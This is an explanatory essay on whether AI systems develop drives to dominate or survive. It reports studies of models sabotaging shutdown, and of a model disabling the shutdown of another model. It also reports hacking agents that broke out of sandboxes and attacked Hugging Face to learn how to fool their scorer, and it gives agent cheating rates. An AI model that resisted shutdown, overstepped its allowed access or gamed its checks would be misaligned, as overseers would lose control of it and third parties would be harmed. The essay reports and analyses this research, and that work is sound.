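The map analogy works best for a machine that only models the world, but Hawkins also wants machines that act. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a thousand or ten thousand robot engineers could prepare Mars for human settlers. In the book he says that nobody would want to send construction robots there and find them lying in the sun all day. He accepts that these machines would need goals and safeguards, and called building those in "a very interesting problem".

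In the story about the tigers, the old brain vetoes the route across the field. Byrnes calls the part that does this the *judge*, and points out that someone would have to write one for the Mars robots. It probably couldn't be another artificial neocortex, because that would need a judge of its own. A reader suggested a neural network that would need no motives and would be trained to recognise good and bad plans. Byrnes was open to the idea but did not know what examples to train it on.

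A simple judge has to approve plans that involve things it has no concept of, such as a lubricant. Suppose robots building a colony need a machine that makes oxygen. The machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant, which has run out. The judge starts with a high score for the colony. Once the artificial neocortex has linked the colony to the oxygen machine, the judge gives the machine some of that score, then passes it back in the same way to the gear and the lubricant. The robots can then work on the lubricant without going through the whole chain of reasons each time, so instrumental goals are part of what makes them useful.

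The same arrangement causes trouble when somebody wants to change an order. Byrnes imagines the owner of Russell's coffee robot coming over to ask for tea instead.

1. The artificial neocortex predicts that the robot will hear the new order, start wanting tea and never fetch the coffee.
2. The judge still scores plans by whether the coffee arrives, so it rejects this one.
3. The artificial neocortex produces another plan, in which the robot turns off its microphone, does not hear the order and fetches the coffee.
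4. The judge approves.

Nobody designed this robot to ignore its second request, though Hawkins assumed somebody would have to. The obvious remedy is a better rule for the judge. In the table, any plan that satisfies the rule gets an illustrative score of 1, and any other plan gets 0.

| The judge's rule | Listen, then fetch tea | Turn off the microphone, then fetch coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 0 | 1 |
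| Carry out the last order received | 1 | 1 |
| Deliver what the owner now wants | 1 | 0 |

The second rule gives the robot no reason to keep listening, though the rule sounds obedient. If tea takes a little longer to make than coffee, the robot does better with its microphone off. The third rule works and seems close to what Hawkins has in mind. But "what the owner now wants" is much harder to put into code than "coffee", especially when the judge is too simple to understand the world. Byrnes agrees that engineers should aim for something like the third rule, but he objects that nobody knows how to install such a goal precisely, and that a sloppy version may give the robot a reason to resist correction.

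Hawkins is himself an example of a learning system at odds with its built-in goals, which is awkward for his argument. A subsection of his book describes how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and he favours doing so. In passages collected in Goodreads' *A Thousand Brains Quotes*, he calls the old brain "an ignorant brute" and blames it for the "alpha-male-type dominance" that dictators seek. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins happily plans to thwart his own old brain but doesn't see what could go wrong with a machine built on similar lines.

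Hawkins could answer that the old brain usually wins, as he says it does when we eat the cake. That is only mildly reassuring, and it doesn't explain where a preference for knowledge over cake comes from. If it comes from the neocortex, then the neocortex has a goal, unlike the map Hawkins compares it to. More likely, the preference grew out of another old-brain drive, such as curiosity. That would be consistent with his theory, but it would also mean that an intelligent creature can use one built-in drive to oppose the others, and the makers of a machine with several goals would have to allow for that.

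### What Hawkins does fear

The neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris pressed Hawkins on these questions in *The Future of Intelligence* (2021). According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a blog post about the debate, Harris argued that people would build machines that nobody fully understood and that thought many times faster than their makers. Hawkins answered that people who fear an existential threat "don't understand what intelligence is" and confuse it with the way humans have treated animals and one another. He thought an intelligent machine would be much more like a smart computer, unless people put bad things in it. They could do that, he said, just as they could make bad cars, "but we don't do that". He also said he worried about it a lot and did not want to do something stupid.

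Hawkins later said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Harris was relying on intuition, while he himself was describing something he understood well enough to build. Fridman replied that engineers could understand how Twitter's recommendation algorithm worked and still not foresee what it would do to a society of millions of users. Hawkins agreed that nobody can predict all the uses of a technology, but said that some things remain impossible, such as software adding a register (a small store inside the processor) to the computer it runs on.

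That is true of registers, but a robot that turns off its microphone is choosing an action its design always allowed, not altering the design. To predict that choice, an engineer needs to know the robot's goal as well as its learning mechanism, and Hawkins's knowledge of the neocortex covers only the mechanism.

In the same interview, Hawkins called AI a dangerous technology, perhaps a particularly dangerous one, and warned about people who would use it badly. Self-replication scares him most. An engineered virus could wipe out humanity without any intelligence, and he concludes in the book that anything able to copy itself is a potential existential threat, while "intelligence, on its own, is not". He did not want anyone ever to create a self-replicating system, and advised against robots that build robots. When Fridman said that companies would find them tempting, Hawkins called for regulation.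 He also doubted that anyone in the next hundred years would build a factory that could make more factories.

The difficulty of making factories gives little protection against a program that copies itself, and Hawkins's warning did cover the virtual world. He treats replication as something that people must deliberately add. But a machine could have a reason to copy itself anyway if doing so would help it finish its job or survive an attempt to delete it, so the replication he fears most may be the same problem as the danger he dismisses.

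Hawkins did not change his mind after ChatGPT arrived. He told Sima in the interview *‘AI will not destroy humanity’* that chatbots have learned only the statistics of text and will stay limited in what they understand unless they can move about and interact with the world. He named misinformation and warfare as dangers but saw no direct existential risk, and referred readers to his book for the reasons.

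### Goals in the Thousand Brains software

Hawkins's team is now building the kind of machine he describes. In *The Thousand Brains Project*, Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) present an early version called Monty, named after the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. It consists of *learning modules*, which they model on the columns of cells that repeat across the neocortex. Each module can learn the shape of an object by moving a sensor over it. The main tests use 77 simulated objects, including a cup and a hammer, which stay still because the simulation has no physics.

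The modules also produce what the team calls *goal states*. Suppose a module has narrowed an object down to a mug or a can of soup. To decide between them, it compares its models of the two, finds that they differ most at the handle, and sends the motor system a goal of pointing the sensor there. The module derives this goal from what it has learned, so nobody has to specify it in advance.

This goal is harmless, but it fits poorly with the claim that an artificial neocortex would have no goals of its own, and even worse with the 2023 defence, which denied that such a system would form subgoals. Clay and colleagues write that another module can split a goal state into "sub-goals", and they plan to let modules pass goals down a chain. They also expect future versions to use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

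The top goal in their example is an "innate requirement", such as a person's wish for more energy. A module that models alertness turns this into the goal of making a cup of coffee and passes it to a module that models the kitchen, which then brings in one that models the coffee machine. Hawkins can fairly point out that the top goal still comes from outside. But the artificial neocortex supplies every goal below it, and those goals are the ones that concern Russell.

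Hawkins has since concentrated on getting the system to do more. In the Thousand Brains Project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025), he listed a larger developer community, a platform and new capabilities among the aims for the coming year. As those capabilities grow, engineers will have to decide what replaces the person's wish at the top of the chain and make sure people can still change it after the machine starts work.

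## LeCun's later case and the conduct of AI agents

In a social media post in 2023, LeCun restated the essay's argument. He wrote that humans will still be the "apex species" when AI systems are more intelligent, because the apex species is the one that sets the agenda. He argued that chimpanzees, baboons, wolves and some people have a drive to dominate, while orangutans lack one because they are not a social species. He expected people to design AI to be like the staff of politicians and business leaders, who are often smarter than their boss but mostly don't want the boss's job.

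Living in ranked groups explains the animal evidence better than testosterone, LeCun's 2019 explanation. His comparison of AI assistants to staff is weaker. One critic replied that dictators often start out as staff, and that nobody knows how to design the assistant LeCun describes. Staff also have reasons to behave that have little to do with ambition. They need their salary, and they would go to prison for holding a minister captive.

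LeCun made the same case to the Financial Times that October. According to Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023), he said that if the smartest people wanted to dominate others, Einstein would have been rich and powerful. Einstein is only one example, and the personality data are better evidence. LeCun also called the debate on existential risk "very premature" until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. He suggested that people could encode "moral character" in machines to stop them going rogue. If machines need moral character, lacking evolved drives is not enough to make them safe.

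### Objective-driven AI

LeCun's plan for keeping machines under control is a design he calls *objective-driven AI*. He described its architecture in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and now chairs AMI Labs, a company he set up after leaving Meta. The design depends on a *world model*, which predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he explains that a machine with such a model can plan by searching for a sequence of actions that leads to a target someone has specified.

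The machine scores each plan and picks the one with the lowest total. Suppose a household robot has to clear a table with a carving knife on it while a child sits nearby. Carrying the knife past the child takes two minutes and waiting for the child to leave takes ten, so if only time counts, the robot won't wait. A *guardrail*, LeCun's later name for a safeguard term, might add 100 to the score of any plan that moves a blade close to a person. The totals are then 102 and 10, and the robot waits. Nobody can talk the robot out of waiting, because the guardrail is a fixed part of the total it minimises. That would be an advantage over a chatbot, which has learned to refuse dangerous requests but may fail to recognise an unfamiliar one.

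In the 2022 paper, the fixed part is the *intrinsic cost*, a number that measures the agent's "discomfort". Byrnes (2023) collects the relevant passages in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, and some of them are hard to reconcile with what LeCun said in 2019. He and Zador had argued that machines would have no survival instinct, but his paper proposes giving robots "hunger", "pain" and "instinctive fears", with hunger standing for low energy reserves. He had told Russell that a coffee robot's interest in its own survival ends when it delivers the coffee, whereas the new agent's goal of minimising its long-run discomfort never ends.

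LeCun had also relied on people changing a machine's objective when it misbehaved. He now wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable and closed to "external modifications", presumably to stop the machine or an intruder from tampering with it. The makers could still replace the machine with a corrected version, but the one being replaced would have a permanent reason to keep its battery charged.

Byrnes argues that a robot built to avoid hunger has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. Removing hunger wouldn't solve the problem, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell also give a machine reasons to seek control. The design therefore needs other terms that make the machine care about people. LeCun's paper has only a few phrases about these, such as feeling good "when perceiving joy in nearby humans".

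Byrnes had to guess how this might work. He suggested that people could watch video from the robot and score each frame for whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers could then train a neural network to predict the scores, freeze the network and make it part of the intrinsic cost. But a robot that strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin until they thanked it might score ten out of ten for joy and praise, and zero for pain. Byrnes says nothing in the design gives a strong reason to expect the robot not to do this, though he does not say it necessarily would.

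This guardrail becomes less reliable as the robot becomes more intelligent, in the sense of searching more plans. Suppose one plan in a million is terrible but gets an excellent score from the frozen network. A robot that considers ten plans will almost certainly not come across one of these, but a robot that compares ten million will find about ten, and it will probably choose one of them because it picks the plan with the best score.

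Byrnes considers this an open technical problem. He works on it himself and invited LeCun to join in. A reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might deal with the problem.

### Bengio's machine without goals

In 2025 Bengio, who had tried to mediate in the 2019 thread, launched LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million in funding, according to Fortune. It aims to build a "non-agentic" AI, which would make predictions without pursuing goals of its own, to help keep other companies' systems safe. The AI would estimate the probability that an agent's next step would hurt someone, and the operators could block the step if the probability was too high.

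In LeCun's terms, Bengio would keep something like the world model and leave out the planner. The system would then have no reason to resist being switched off, much as Hawkins's map has no goals of its own. But people also want machines that book flights and write software, and a good predictor can become part of an agent if somebody keeps asking it which action would work best and carries out the answer. Bengio's plan to use his system to monitor other machines allows for this, since it assumes that companies will keep building agents.

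### Agents and the off switch

In 2019 LeCun could object that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Companies now sell *AI agents*, systems that carry out a task by taking many actions on their own, so researchers can observe what a machine without evolved drives does when someone tries to stop it. Most of these agents run on language models rather than LeCun's design, so their behavior is evidence about his claim that machines lack such drives but provides little evidence about his guardrails.

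In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even when the researchers had told it to allow it. Other models resisted less often.

Google DeepMind researchers built a similar test to find out why. The table gives the results for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro over 1,000 runs of each version, as reported in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*

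| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an order to comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, with news that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has finished the task | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure makes the resistance look worse than it was, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. Often the model was trying to submit its answers early or save its work. When it resisted despite a warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or not losing its progress. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting under the clearer instructions, in 500 runs each.

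A creature with a survival instinct should resist most when it learns that it is about to be wiped, but Gemini did not resist at all. The last row also supports LeCun's point that a machine no longer has a reason to stay on once it has finished its job. Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive. Palisade's researchers broadly agree, and say they never claimed that the models had a general wish to survive.

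But Russell never claimed that either. The models apparently resisted for the same kind of reason as his coffee robot, to get the job done. One commenter on the Google DeepMind study argued that a model may see that avoiding shutdown would help with its task and still give more weight to an explicit order. On this view, clearer instructions outweigh the instrumental reason to avoid shutdown but don't remove it. Another commenter replied that this showed only a narrow concern with the current task, not a general tendency to stay alive. That is a fair limit on the evidence, but Russell's example requires only the narrow concern.

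The instructions also had to be worded well. Some resistance remained when Palisade used its own clearer instructions, and Google DeepMind found that Palisade's wording worked less well than DeepMind's. In 89 per cent of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite a warning, its reasoning had raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. A model that treats the message as a possible trick may behave differently when the shutdown is real.

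Later work has produced mixed results. Fortune (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation once they removed language stressing the importance of the model's goal. Businesses almost never use such language in the instructions they give their models. But Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues used no such language and still found models protecting other models from shutdown. In some runs, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model with which its past interactions had been good.

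This is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task, unless the task required the other model. The behavior may arise because language models learn from human writing, which is full of people standing up for their friends. If so, a machine could pick up something like an evolved drive by imitation, without natural selection or anyone deciding to build it in. The 2019 essay did not consider this possibility. However, the experiments don't establish it, and protecting another model is very different from seeking to dominate.

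### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. Some exercises had been made impossible by mistake.

With help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated what happened next. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and had nothing to do with their exercises.

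Hundreds of agents attacked a company, mainly, it seems, to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They already knew how to produce the flags without doing the exercises, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

The agents showed little sign of a drive to dominate, or even to survive. Some deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer responded, as one of the investigators describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The broad pattern is clear, though METR's team may have missed some motives because it worked quickly and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the records.

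The agents did form a kind of hierarchy. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. The coordinating agent complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and seems to have taken charge because coordination would help it get a passing score. The others were free to ignore it, so this was much milder than domination. But this agent had no ancestors that competed for rank, so its behavior shows that an agent can start directing others without an evolved desire to do so.

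LeCun was unworried, and told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test software, and called such incidents "totally preventable".

If he meant that the agents were trying to get a passing score, he was right, and the incident supports his view that machines do not develop a lust for power by themselves. But nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face, and METR found that agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Russell's side can cite the incident just as easily, because the agents did real harm while pursuing an ordinary goal. LeCun had said in 2019 that this kind of danger would arise only if people gave superintelligent machines foolish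 objectives without safeguards. These agents were not superintelligent, but a passing score on impossible exercises was a poor objective, and the main safeguard leaked.

Sandboxes had been part of LeCun's case for optimism. Fortune (2023) reported in June that he was confident people were "not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems without first testing them thoroughly in sandboxes. OpenAI did use sandboxes, and the agents caused the harm during the test. Better sandboxes might well have prevented it, but an agent that stays inside only because it cannot get out is less reassuring than one that has no reason to leave.

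In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun gave other reasons not to fear AI. Park Ji-eun (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports him saying that present-day AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that AI with proper safety standards is safer to develop than a jet aircraft. He also expects progress to be too gradual for an all-powerful AI to appear suddenly. These may be good reasons not to fear today's systems, but if machines are safe partly because they are not smart enough, greater intelligence could make them more dangerous even without a drive to dominate.

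### Do more capable models behave worse?

So far, more capable models do not seem to cheat more often. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an agent as cheating if it breaks a task's rules or goes outside the task's scope to reach the goal. Every model in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* sometimes tried to cheat in hacking exercises, but there was no clear trend with capability. AISI thinks much depends on how developers train each model.

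The security company Gray Swan found large differences between models on more ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats every variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others that Faisal and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported.

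| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models available cheat least, and the rates for Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so intelligence doesn't automatically lead to cheating. This fits LeCun's view that people can correct machines as they go along. But even the lowest rate is not zero. If everyday work resembled Gray Swan's scenarios, a company that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a million tasks could expect about 8,000 cases of cheating.

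Another test was less encouraging. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this earlier version of Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI simulated every action and switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, so the result shows what the model would attempt, not whether it would succeed in real use. Telling agents not to misbehave reduces misconduct but does not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models increasingly strict instructions not to cheat on hacking exercises, and the rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent.

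None of this conduct is domination. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, for example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The cheating figures are poor evidence about whether a machine would ever seize power, but they do show how often agents put finishing a task ahead of limits that people expect them to respect.

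Minor misbehavior may also lead to worse misbehavior. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. AISI warns that even if the rate of cheating stays the same, more capable models may find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect.
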